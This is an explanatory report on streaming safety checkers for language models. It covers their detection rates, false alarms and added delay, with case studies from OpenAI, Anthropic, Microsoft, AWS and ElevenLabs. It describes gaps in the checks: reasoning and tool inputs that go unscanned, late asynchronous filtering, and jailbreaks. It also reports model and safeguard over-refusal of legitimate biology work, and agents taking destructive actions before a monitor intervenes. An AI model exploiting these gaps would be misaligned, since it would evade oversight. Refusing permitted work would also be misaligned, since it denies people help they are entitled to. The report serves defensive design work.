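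Other studies report how much of the answer the checker read before stopping the answer. The Streaming Content Monitor needed 18% of the tokens on average and caught half of the harmful answers within the first 10%. SentGuard needed between 4.7% and 26.7%, depending on the test set. These percentages help estimate how much computation was saved, but they don't show how much harm the user saw, because the first 18% of an answer may be only a polite introduction or may already contain harmful instructions.

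### SentGuard and its competitors

Yu and colleagues compared checkers on five test sets, including StreamSafe. Each checker judged the answer after every sentence. The table averages the results over the five sets. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google that received instructions for the task but no special training.

| Checker | Unsafe answers flagged within two sentences | Harmless answers flagged at any point |
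|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, whole-answer version | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.6% | 9.0% |

On complete answers, the top two checkers scored almost the same, with an average F1 of 88.7 for SentGuard and 88.5 for the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard. GPT-5.5 was close behind with 86.1, although it missed a third of the unsafe answers in the first two sentences. A developer who chooses a streaming checker by its score on complete answers could easily pick one that is poor at catching unsafe answers early.

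SentGuard has an advantage on StreamSafe because its training data came from the same source. Without that set, SentGuard flagged 90.7% of unsafe answers within two sentences and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 77.8%, while their false-alarm rates were nearly equal at 8.1% and 8.5%. The gap in detection was widest on WildGuardTest, where SentGuard flagged 88.7% and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 52.8%. On XSTest, it was less than three percentage points.

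The model in the running example writes two of SentGuard's short "sentences" in about 0.4 seconds, and few answers can contain much harm by then. The measure counts from the start of the answer, not from the first harmful words, and the checker also reads the request. Some of the early flags are probably correct guesses that the answer is starting to comply with a harmful request.

Much of SentGuard's speed in flagging unsafe answers comes from its training data. Yu and colleagues cut answers at sentence boundaries and labeled each partial answer according to the text so far. In unsafe answers, they took more samples around the first unsafe sentence, where the correct label changes. They also trained a version on complete answers only, for comparison. On WildGuardTest, adding partial answers raised the share of unsafe answers flagged within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7% and moved the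 average first flag from sentence 8.9 to sentence 2.6. On StreamSafe, the share rose from 66.9% to 89.8%.

The comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates for the version trained on complete answers, so part of the gain could come from flagging more answers overall, including harmless ones. This probably doesn't explain most of the gain on WildGuardTest, where the final SentGuard flagged only 4.5% of harmless answers.

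### What a 7% false-alarm rate would mean

If SentGuard's average rate of 7.41% held, a product that gives a million harmless answers a day would cut off about 74,000 of them. Many users would not know why their answer had stopped.

Most of the stops would also be mistakes. In Mishra and colleagues' data, 3.66% of the answers were harmful, or about 37 in 1,000. Even if the checker caught all 37, it would also stop 71 of the 963 harmless answers, so about two thirds of its stops would be wrong. Roughly half of the prompts Mishra and colleagues chose were labeled malicious, and ordinary users send far fewer malicious prompts. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, the checker would stop about 74 harmless answers for every harmful one.

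The rate on ordinary traffic should be lower than 7.41%, because the test sets contain many harmless answers on sensitive subjects. A request for a pasta recipe is much less likely to cause a false alarm than a question about how poisons work. Some false alarms also reflect disagreements about policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that treating controversial requests as unsafe raised the F1 of its 8-billion-parameter whole-answer checker from 76.0 to 91.4 on one test set and lowered it from 81.3 to 68.8 on another. The checker's output was the same either way, but the people who labeled the two sets used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

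Much lower rates are possible when the policy is narrow. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which covers only weapons capable of mass casualties, flagged 0.05% of real traffic. A general content filter also has to judge insults, medical advice and fiction, where it is harder to decide what counts as a violation.

A developer can find the relevant rate by running the checker on a sample of the product's own harmless answers, exactly as it would run in use, and recording the highest score in each answer. Setting the threshold so that only 0.1% of these highest scores exceed it accounts for repeated checks and correlated errors without a formula. If the checker needs two flags in a row, the developer instead records the highest score that two consecutive checks both reached.

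The sample has to be large. If the checker wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, a sample of 5,000 would produce about five false alarms, and anything from one to ten would be unsurprising. The developer also has to repeat the measurement after changing how often the checker runs or how long the answers are, since both change how many chances the checker has to make a mistake.

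## Holding back only some requests or some kinds of content

So far, every answer in the running example has been handled the same way, whatever the user asked. A developer can instead hold back text only where trouble seems likely. The developer chooses which text to hold back using a signal that takes little computation, and streams the rest as usual. The signal can be the user's recent behavior, the content of one request or answer, or the kind of rule the text might break.

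Holding back only some answers can save a lot of waiting. Suppose the signal picks out 5% of answers, and the server holds each of those for the full 8.1 seconds but starts showing the others after 0.02 seconds. The average wait for the first word is then about 0.42 seconds.

However, if the signal misses a harmful answer, the careful checker never examines it. If the signal picks out 90 of every 100 harmful answers and the careful checker catches 95% of those, the system catches only about 86. The developer can make the signal more sensitive, but then more harmless answers have to wait.

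### Delays for suspected users

OpenAI describes delays for individual users in a guide for developers who build apps on its models. If someone using such an app may be violating the company's policies, OpenAI may run additional checks before sending that person any of the answer. The answer begins to stream if it passes; otherwise the request stops and no text appears. Other users see their text immediately. OpenAI suggests showing a loading spinner during the delay.

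The requests come from the app, so OpenAI needs a way to tell the app's users apart. It recommends that developers attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a code that stays the same for each user, such as a scrambled version of their email address. If requests don't include one, OpenAI may have to act against the developer's whole organization.

The delay is the mildest of several measures. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier from its models, and it currently has no way to unblock one. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, the organization gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. A delay is easier to justify on weak evidence than a block, because a user delayed by mistake loses some time but keeps access.

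### Extra checks on biology and cybersecurity

In June 2026, OpenAI explained to users how similar checks worked in its developer interface and its coding tool, Codex, with ChatGPT to follow. A check could start if the current request or answer looked risky, or if the account had recently sent many biology or cybersecurity requests that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged.

In the second case, the checks could temporarily apply to everything the account sent to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, the two larger models in that family, so a virologist might have to wait even for help with a birthday speech. Once ChatGPT was included, activity in either Codex or ChatGPT could slow down requests in the other. The checks would end when recent activity no longer met the criteria and the temporary period had run out, but new requests that looked risky could extend that period.

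During a check, Codex users saw the notice "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." If the answer failed the check, they saw "This content can't be shown." OpenAI said that a notice didn't by itself mean it had found a violation.

Users who didn't want to wait could sometimes retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model without these additional checks. OpenAI's other safeguards still applied to Luna, and Codex would not switch models without the user's permission. For an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had automatically rerouted high-risk traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety*. Delaying the answer lets users who are willing to wait keep the stronger model.

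By the end of July, OpenAI had published a shorter version of its explanation, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. It covers ChatGPT as well as Codex and the developer interface, but leaves out what triggers the checks, which models are affected and the option to retry, so those details may have changed.

### Pausing a stream halfway

OpenAI can also interrupt an answer that has already started to appear. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activations while it writes. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful text is coming, the server pauses the stream, runs a separate check, and then either blocks the rest of the answer or resumes.

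Someone reading at a steady pace may never notice this check. In the running example, after a quarter of a second the screen holds enough unread text to cover a 2-second pause. But someone waiting to copy the finished answer may have to wait the full 2 extra seconds. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the model keeps writing into a buffer during the pause. If it does, an early pause might not delay the last word.

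OpenAI introduced this system for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but not Luna, and uses it for higher-risk cases. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that Astra has it too. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models of the same name, so only Sol has the activation classifiers.

All conversations with these models also go through a two-stage check. A fast classifier determines whether the text is about a sensitive area of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model, the safety reasoner, assigns the answer to a threat category, if any fits, and blocks it if the risk is high. On a deliberately difficult test set for GPT-5.6, the two stages together caught 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity examples.

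The reasoner is too slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), which accompanied two similar public models called gpt-oss-safeguard, describes two ways the company deals with this. Smaller classifiers select what the reasoner reads, and "in some circumstances" the reasoner checks text without delaying the stream to the user. The company doesn't list the circumstances.

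A slower checker is not always more accurate. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, a slower model that reasons from a written policy. A developer should therefore compare the two on real examples before making users wait for the slower one.

### A first check that costs almost nothing

At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues measured how much computing a two-stage system can save. Their production version of Constitutional Classifiers++ works as follows:

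1. The linear probe described in the previous section scores every exchange while the model writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier, which the researchers trained from the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses the exchange if the result is too high.

The formula for the combined score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

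Suppose the threshold for refusal is 0, the probe gives a suspicious score of 2, and the classifier gives −3. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which is below the threshold, so the answer continues. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal. The probe is still useful even if most of its flags are false alarms, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

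The cost of a two-stage system is roughly

total cost = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

In an earlier version without the probe, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second, and it passed about 10% of traffic on to the second. If checking everything with the second-stage classifier takes 1 unit of compute, that version takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, more than three quarters of it in the first stage. The probe uses almost no extra compute because it reuses numbers that the main model has already computed. With the probe, the total falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier version's.

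The production system needs about a fortieth as much computation as the single large classifier that Anthropic had tested before. Two-stage checking accounts for only part of this reduction, because replacing the large classifier with an updated one had already cut the computation to a third.

The system that uses less compute did not seem easier to defeat. Paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on it, and two in 226,000 attempts on the single classifier. These weaknesses are too few to show which system is safer.

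Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the server holds text back while the larger classifier works. Their test on real traffic could not measure the effect on users because it was a shadow deployment, in which the system scores exchanges without acting on the results. If the server holds the text, about one request in 18 includes a pause. Otherwise, the user in the running example would receive another 100 tokens during a 2-second check.

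### Different treatment for different kinds of content

A developer can also check for some kinds of content before the text is displayed and for others afterward. *Synchronous and asynchronous content filtering*, a patent that Salesforce received in February 2026, describes a system with separate detectors for hateful speech, profanity, bias, toxicity and factual accuracy. The customer chooses when each one runs. For example, a company might never want users to see hateful speech but be willing to let a swear word appear briefly.

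Each detector can have its own buffer. In the patent's example, the profanity detector's buffer holds 5 tokens and the factual accuracy detector's holds 20. A component that tracks the results releases a token only after every detector that runs before display has examined it and none has flagged it. The token then goes to the detectors that run after display, and if any of them flags it, the system removes it from the screen.

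The slowest before-display detector sets the wait. In the running example, with 0.1 seconds for each check, the two detectors need

- profanity: 5 / 50 + 0.1 = 0.2 seconds,
- factual accuracy: 20 / 50 + 0.1 = 0.5 seconds.

The first words appear after 0.5 seconds if both checks run before display, or after 0.2 seconds if the factual accuracy detector runs after display. In the second case, the user may see up to 25 tokens of a false claim before the system removes it.

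Checking for the worst content before display and for milder problems afterwards may still make users wait a long time, because harmful content can take the longest to recognize. A swear word is obvious within a few tokens, while the fraudulent email discussed earlier looked harmless for more than 300. Checking for fraud before display could therefore cause a far longer wait than checking for profanity.

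What to hold back also depends on whether removing the text later would do any good. The patent would let users create their own detectors, for instance for film spoilers or sports scores. The stakes are minor, but such a detector is of little use unless it runs before display, because a reader who has seen a film's ending can't forget it when the text disappears.

When the answer is complete, the system can run all of it through some or all of the detectors again and replace it with a corrected version. Meanwhile, the app can show a progress bar or disable some buttons. For example, a customer service tool could disable the "send" button so that an employee can read a draft but can't forward it until the final check is done. The patent contains no measurements of accuracy or delay, and it doesn't show that Salesforce uses the design.

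### One request in 18

Holding back only some kinds of content treats all users alike, because every answer goes through the same detectors. Holding back answers only for particular requests or users treats users differently, and average delays do not show this difference.

Suppose the server holds text during the second check, as in OpenAI's system, and escalates 5.5% of requests, as in Anthropic's. If each of these requests waits 2 extra seconds, the mean wait rises by

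0.055 × 2 = 0.11 seconds

The delay averages 0.11 seconds, which few people would notice, but one request in 18 waits the full 2 seconds and the rest don't wait at all. The 2 seconds is an assumption, because OpenAI doesn't say how long its checks take.

Other common statistics can be misleading too. The median doesn't change. The 95th percentile, which many engineers use to track slow responses, rises by about 2 seconds if 5.5% of requests wait, but might not change if 4.5% do.

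In practice, the delays depend on what people ask. If they were random, someone who sent 40 requests a day would have about two delayed and lose 4 or 5 seconds. Instead, a teacher planning lessons might never have a request delayed, while someone whose whole account is under extra checks could have all 40 delayed and lose 80 seconds. If Codex called the model 300 times during a long programming task, the same delay on every call would add 10 minutes.

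Most of this waiting would affect people whose requests the system eventually allows. In Anthropic's figures, about 5,450 of every 5,500 escalated requests would have passed the second check.

### The burden on biologists and security researchers

Users are most likely to wait if their ordinary work resembles what the checkers look for. OpenAI's fast classifier selects text by topic, so a vaccine researcher's questions can trigger the second check even if nothing about them is suspicious. Anthropic's probe looks for signs of a harmful exchange instead, but the company's researchers found it flagged more harmless scientific requests than their larger classifiers did.

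Some researchers say these safeguards have disrupted their work. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a July 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, csernab reported that OpenAI's tools often withheld answers to ordinary requests, such as debugging code or summarizing results. In another forum post, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a paying user from a biology lab said they were limited in half of their work. Two complaints aren't enough to establish how common the problem is, but OpenAI itself warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The company expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

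In tests by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures include refusals by the model itself, not just blocks by the checkers.

Critics can also argue that the burden falls on honest researchers, who ask their questions plainly, rather than on attackers, who try to disguise theirs. In every round of testing on GPT-5.6, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, often within hours. The testers could see much more of the safeguards than an ordinary attacker, and OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak they reported. Still, the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

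The main reply is that the possible harm is severe and some people do ask for dangerous instructions. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* cites a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step instructions that, according to employees, a high school biology student could follow. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, in case they blocked health researchers. Sparing researchers every inconvenience can therefore let dangerous instructions reach other users.

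Delaying a response for a second check is also milder than refusing to answer, because most harmless requests that look suspicious still get an answer. Without the second check, a developer has to refuse everything the first stage flags, or make the first stage less sensitive and miss more harmful answers.

This reply works better for checks on single requests than on whole accounts. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases, but it still used account-level checks for GPT-5.6. An account's history is useful because an attacker can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable, and OpenAI expects anyone developing a biological weapon to need repeated help with problems along the way. But a working biologist also asks a long series of related questions about failed experiments.

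OpenAI tries to separate the two groups through Trusted Access, which gives vetted users looser restrictions. Individual security researchers can apply by verifying their identity, but the biology program is for organizations, which excludes independent biologists and those whose employers don't apply. The user from the biology lab objected to this exclusion. Letting individual biologists verify their identity would help some of them, but it would also give attackers more accounts to steal or impersonate.

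The researchers complain mainly about answers they never received. Waiting a few seconds for a useful answer would be a much smaller problem, so reducing wrong refusals would probably help them more than speeding up the checks. The number of people affected is unclear. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* predicts an impact on "only a small portion of traffic", which could mean occasional interruptions for many users or constant interruptions for a few. OpenAI would have to count delays and refusals per account to find out which.

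## Hidden reasoning, tool calls and speech

So far, the model in the running example has started answering immediately, and the user has read the answer on a screen. Many models reason for a while before they answer, and some send emails, write code or speak aloud. These differences change how long a check makes people wait and how much harm can occur if the check comes late.

### Checks that run while the model reasons

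A reasoning model writes working notes before its answer. Suppose the model in the running example writes 500 tokens of notes before its 400-token answer. The user waits 10 seconds for the answer to begin, with or without a checker.

A checker can read the request while the model reasons. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a developer using Qwen3Guard-Stream sends the request to the model and the checker at the same time, and the developer's system can interrupt the conversation if the checker flags the request. Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, offers a similar "during-call" mode, which holds the response until both the model and the check on the request have finished. Even a careful check that takes 5 seconds would add nothing to a 10-second wait, but the provider pays for reasoning it may throw away. Writer's "pre-call" mode avoids this by checking the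 request before calling the model, but then every user waits for the check.

The checker can also read the reasoning as the model writes it and finish about 0.1 seconds after the reasoning ends. It can't check the answer during those 10 seconds because the model hasn't written it yet.

| Text that must pass before any of the answer appears | First visible answer text | Added by checking |
|---|---|---|
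| None | 10.0 seconds | None |
| Request | 10.0 seconds | None |
| Request and reasoning | 10.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Request, reasoning and first 50 tokens of the answer | 11.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Request, reasoning and whole answer | 18.1 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

Checking the reasoning is most useful when the reasoning reveals what the answer will contain. If it includes a plan to list the ingredients for a poison, the server can stop before the first word of the answer. The StreamSafe test set from Yu and colleagues labels sentences in both the reasoning and the answer. SentGuard flagged 99.8% of the test set's unsafe examples within six sentences. But these examples average only about 180 tokens, judging by the savings Yu and colleagues report, so they don't show how well SentGuard would handle thousands of tokens of reasoning.

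Other checkers raised many false alarms on the same set. Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of the harmless examples at some point, compared with at most 15% on each of the other four test sets. This may be because a model can mention dangerous details in its notes while deciding to refuse, or because the researchers designed many of the requests to look harmful.

A flag in a model's hidden reasoning is a better reason to delay the answer than to refuse it, because the user hasn't seen the reasoning and the model may still decline the request. The server could hold the whole answer until it is checked if the reasoning looks dangerous, and stream it otherwise.

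### Reasoning that users can see

If an app displays a model's reasoning, text that a check would flag can reach the user before the answer begins. Amazon's Bedrock can return the reasoning to the developer's app, according to AWS's *ReasoningContentBlock*. But Bedrock's guardrails check model responses "excluding reasoning content blocks", according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A developer who shows the reasoning to occupy users during the wait is therefore showing them text that the guardrails haven't checked, even if the guardrails check the whole answer before it is displayed.

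When safety systems flagged part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, the service returned that part encrypted, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*. The app couldn't display it but could send it back with the next request, so the model kept its context. Claude 4 models don't return these encrypted blocks. In the November 2026 test described earlier, by contrast, DeepSeek's chatbot displayed its reasoning, then deleted it.

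### Holding a tool call

In a tool call, the model names a program to run and supplies its inputs, such as the recipient, subject and text of an email. The software needs the complete call before it can send the email. In the running example, the model takes 4 seconds to write a 200-token call, and a check adds 0.1 seconds. The user loses no reading time, and the check can stop an email that can't be taken back once it is sent.

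These short delays add up over long tasks. Microsoft offers checks on both the tool call and the tool's result. It estimates that each check adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, so running both on 300 calls in a row would add 30 to 60 seconds. Both checks are in preview and cover only agents built with Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service. Developers also need to make sure the checks are on, because an agent's own guardrail completely replaces the one on its model. If the agent's guardrail has no controls for tool calls, the calls go through unscanned.

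Bedrock has a similar gap. Its filter for personal information doesn't read the inputs to tool calls, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. If an agent calls a tool to save a customer's email address, for instance, the address is stored unmasked. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* describes a fix for agents built with the Strands toolkit. A short program runs just before each tool call, sends the inputs to the guardrail and cancels the call if the guardrail flags them. It also checks what the tool returns, because a tool may return a web page containing text that misleads the model.

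AWS's sample program would need more work before it could protect an email tool. It checks only plain-text inputs, so it would skip a list of recipients. It also checks each input separately, so it can't check whether a message is appropriate for its recipient. For example, a salary table may be fine to send to the payroll office but not to a customer.

Checking the content of a tool call also doesn't show whether the user wanted the action. A folder's name is harmless text, even in a command to delete the wrong folder. OpenAI recommends human approval for consequential actions. In the toolkit described in OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval, and the app asks the user before the tool runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK can also store a paused task and resume it after someone approves the call. The delay then depends on how quickly that person responds,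 and it could last hours.

### OpenAI's misalignment monitoring

An agent can also keep working while a separate system reviews what it does. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly in high-stakes situations, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The system reviews the model's reasoning and actions in the background and can stop the conversation.

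A request blocked before streaming begins returns an HTTP 403 error with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. The stream can also stop after part of the output has arrived, so the developer's program has to watch for errors throughout. OpenAI tells developers to halt further actions, avoid retrying automatically and have someone compare the agent's actions with the intended work. There is no general way to resume the conversation.

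Coverage depends on which of OpenAI's interfaces the developer uses and how the program preserves the conversation between requests:

| Type of request | Monitored? | Stopped automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes | No, but the developer can receive alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

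OpenAI can recognize and block a new request that continues a flagged conversation if the request uses persisted reasoning, a WebSocket or compaction. Persisted reasoning carries the model's notes from one request to the next, a WebSocket is a connection that stays open, and compaction condenses a long conversation. Chat Completions requests still go through OpenAI's other safety checks.

Because the review runs behind the agent, the agent can finish harmful actions before the review catches them. If an agent deletes a file every half second and the review takes 5 seconds, ten files are gone before the agent is stopped, and stopping the request doesn't restore them. (OpenAI doesn't publish the actual review time.) OpenAI also warns that an alert reporting a successful block doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. Monitoring can cut short a series of bad actions, but if even one would be unacceptable,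 the developer has to hold each action until it passes a check.

### Checking code before it is saved

Generated code can't damage a computer until someone runs it. In the guide that recommends checking 1,000 characters at a time, AWS therefore advises against checking code continuously. It recommends checks when the user's request arrives, when the code is complete, and before the assistant saves the code to a file or commits it (records it in the project's history). AWS compares this to a pre-commit hook, a script that tests code when a programmer commits it.

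Running fewer checks also means rereading the same text less often. On each turn, a coding assistant sends the model the same 2,000 to 5,000 characters of instructions and tool definitions, along with the earlier conversation. The user's new message may be only 200 characters long. Checking that message alone uses one billing unit per safeguard, while checking it with the instructions and tool definitions uses three to six, not counting the earlier conversation.

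AWS's sample program checks each changed file and does not save it if the guardrail finds a violation. It divides the file into pieces of 1,000 characters with no overlap, so a 20-character password would fall across two pieces at 19 of every 1,000 starting positions, or about 2%.

A check at the commit point comes in time for some harms but too late for others. A leaked password or a destructive script usually does its damage after someone saves or runs the code. But a person who asks for malware can copy it from the screen while the assistant is still writing. Text between the checkpoints has already crossed a trust boundary if the user can see it, although AWS calls this text ephemeral and says it hasn't. For sessions in which a violation must stop the code immediately, AWS recommends checking every 1,000 characters during the stream.

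The check also covers only certain problems. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025) announced filters for harmful content and personal information in code, including comments and variable names. A program that deletes the wrong database may contain neither, so developers still need tests and code review.

### Pauses in conversation

People notice delays in speech much sooner than delays in text. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, a 2015 review by Levinson and Torreira, reports that the most common gap between speakers in recorded Dutch, English and Swedish conversations was about 200 milliseconds, and that 70% to 82% of speaker changes took less than half a second. Average gaps vary between studies. *Human turn-taking development* cites an average of 59 milliseconds across 24 languages, and *Wait for It* (2026)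 cites 239 milliseconds for English. How researchers treat overlapping speech may explain part of the difference.

*Wait for It* also cites a 1996 claim by Clark that people interpret any gap above 200 milliseconds as hesitation, confusion or social disengagement. This is implausible as a strict limit, because 41% to 45% of the gaps in the Dutch, English and Swedish recordings were longer.

Voice assistants are slower than people even without a safety check. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) found that the online service for Qwen3-Omni, a model that can speak, took an average of 702 milliseconds to produce its first sound. A half-second check would raise this to 1.2 seconds. The virtual agent experiment described earlier, from *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, used delays of 1.5 to 6.5 seconds.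 The researchers didn't tell participants that the speeds differed, but 25 of the 54 gave fast replies as the main reason for choosing their favorite agent.

### Checking speech while it plays

Speech is slower than text generation, so a checker has time to work after the audio starts. By default, OpenAI's voice toolkit checks the transcript every 100 characters while the audio plays, and again when the transcript is complete. At an assumed speaking speed of 150 words a minute, 100 characters take about 7 seconds to say. The model in the running example writes them in about 0.4 seconds, so a 0.1-second check finishes when the voice has spoken only one or two words.

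The check works only if the transcript arrives well before the audio. If both arrive at the same pace, the user may hear about 17 words before the check starts. OpenAI says only that the check "often" comes in time. Developers can also choose a longer interval, and one of 500 characters contains about 33 seconds of speech.

Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop the speech. If the system generates audio as fast as text, the whole 300-word answer is ready after 8 seconds, with nearly two minutes of speech still to play. When something interrupts a response, OpenAI's toolkit automatically clears the waiting audio on a WebRTC connection, but on a WebSocket connection the app has to stop the playback itself. If it doesn't, the user could hear a passage more than a minute after the checker flagged it.

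The voice company ElevenLabs lets developers choose between starting speech immediately and waiting for the check. According to ElevenLabs' *Guardrails*, users in the immediate mode often hear less than 500 milliseconds of audio, or about one word, before a block. Waiting for the check typically adds 200 to 500 milliseconds of delay. The company recommends the immediate mode for voice and the waiting mode for text, even though an app can delete text but not spoken words.

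False alarms are particularly disruptive in the immediate mode, because the system can respond only by ending the call. A caller with a harmless question may hear the line go dead. If the system waits for the check, it can instead have the model try again, up to three times. Each attempt lengthens the pause, and ElevenLabs warns that the waiting mode can behave less predictably in voice calls.

### Text first, then speech

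A developer can avoid much of this problem by having the model write text before the system turns it into speech. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends this "chained" design for customer support and for tasks that need approvals. The app can wait for an approved answer before it generates audio. Qwen3-Omni has a similar division inside a single system. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), its Thinker writes text and its Talker speaks it, so a safety filter can act between them.

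With this design, releasing checked chunks adds very little delay. A 10-token clause takes 0.2 seconds to write, 0.1 seconds to check and about 3 seconds to say. While the voice speaks the first clause, the model and the checker can finish the next several, so the user notices only the initial 0.3 seconds. Holding the whole answer would mean 8.1 seconds of silence.

A stock phrase can fill a short pause. OpenAI suggests that voice agents say something to gain time before they use a tool, and the same could work for a safety check. "Let me look into that" takes about 2 seconds to say, longer than the half-second that ElevenLabs gives for a typical slow check. A phrase that the developer wrote in advance doesn't need checking.

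Checking the sound directly is harder because speech has no punctuation. Yu and colleagues, whose SentGuard divides text at punctuation marks, note that harmful content in audio can unfold without clear sentence boundaries. Silence is a poor substitute for punctuation because people pause mid-sentence and run other sentences together. Dividing the sound differently would also require new training data, with labels for stretches of audio instead of written sentences. Using a transcript avoids this difficulty but can lose the tone of voice, which may be all that distinguishes a friendly "I know where you live" from a threat.

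## What developers choose and how to set the delay

Azure OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock both check streamed text before displaying it unless the developer changes the setting. But suppliers choose these defaults, and Microsoft and AWS don't say in their guides to the two modes how many customers switch. The evidence on what developers accept comes from settings, complaints and design documents, which show what suppliers are willing to offer and what annoys some developers, but not how many developers tolerate the delay.

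### Defaults

By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library holds back the whole answer until it is checked, and OpenAI recommends this where assurance or compliance matters most. NVIDIA says that its NeMo Guardrails returns an error if a developer tries to stream an answer with output checks attached without turning on a separate setting. Developers therefore have to choose streaming, but they don't have to decide whether users see unchecked text, because NeMo shows it by default once the setting is on.

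Kong makes gateway software that passes messages between apps and models. By default, its connection to Bedrock's guardrails checks only the user's request, according to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*. The answer isn't checked, so the guardrails don't delay it.

The fact that developers keep a default is weak evidence that they prefer it. Outsiders can't distinguish an Azure customer who compared both modes for a month and kept the slower default from one who never opened the filter settings.

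### How Azure opened its faster filter

Developers complained about Azure's buffering before Microsoft offered an alternative. In May 2023, 陆 reported in *problem with streaming chat api* that Azure's output arrived a line at a time, while OpenAI's own interface streamed properly. Two weeks later, another user replied that the content filter might be the cause. This user suggested applying to Microsoft to disable it and hoped for a better option.

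In November 2023, Microsoft announced an asynchronous filter. FedericoZarfati (2023) explained in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* that it would be open only to customers who had applied and been approved to modify their filters, because late warnings could let users see harmful passages that the ordinary filter would have stopped. Acceptable uses ranged from summarization and search to code generation and chat, so access probably depended more on who the customer was than on what they were building.

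In May 2024, Microsoft opened the filter to all Azure OpenAI customers, according to its *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*. Less than six months earlier, it had been vetting the customers who took the risk of using the filter. New copyright terms for the filter took effect on 21 May. They exclude some of the text that it flags late, which leaves customers with part of the legal cost.

Microsoft's *Performance and latency* suggests that a more drastic option, disabling the filters, might be worth exploring for some lower-risk applications, but it describes the delay from filtering as necessary for many others.

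### What developers complain about

In the undated forum thread *Azure OpenAI streaming vs. OpenAI directly*, Alex asked why Azure had begun to send whole sentences. Another developer replied that users often waited a while before several paragraphs appeared at once, and called the experience "very poor".

The advice to change the filter has spread beyond Microsoft's forums. Vercel publishes the AI SDK, a toolkit for building apps on language models, and its *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* passes on a fix that users had reported, switching the filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter". It doesn't mention that the app's users will then see text before the filter has checked it. A developer who follows the advice to fix jerky text could weaken the product's safety without realizing it.

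Vercel's own solution is a function that releases the text one word at a time after it arrives from Azure. This is safer because the checks still come first. It smooths out the lumps but doesn't shorten the initial wait. Since many of the complaints are about lumps, some of these developers may not need the asynchronous filter.

Developers also reported problems after switching to the asynchronous filter. Eley (2024), in *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, found that answers based on the company's own documents ended too soon under the asynchronous filter but were complete under the default. Another developer wrote in *Problems with Azure Assistant API* (April 2025) that the whole answer still arrived at once with the asynchronous filter on. Both problems may have been software bugs unrelated to the filter's design.

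These posts show that the delay bothers some developers enough that they look for a way around it. They can't show how common this is, because people who are content with a default have no reason to write about it.

### Anthropic's limit on delay

In Anthropic's 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues list the practical requirements for a safeguard. It has to keep computing costs and delay reasonable, wrongly block few legitimate requests, and preserve both streaming and the time to first token. Holding back the whole answer would have failed the last requirement, so they built a checker that scores every token.

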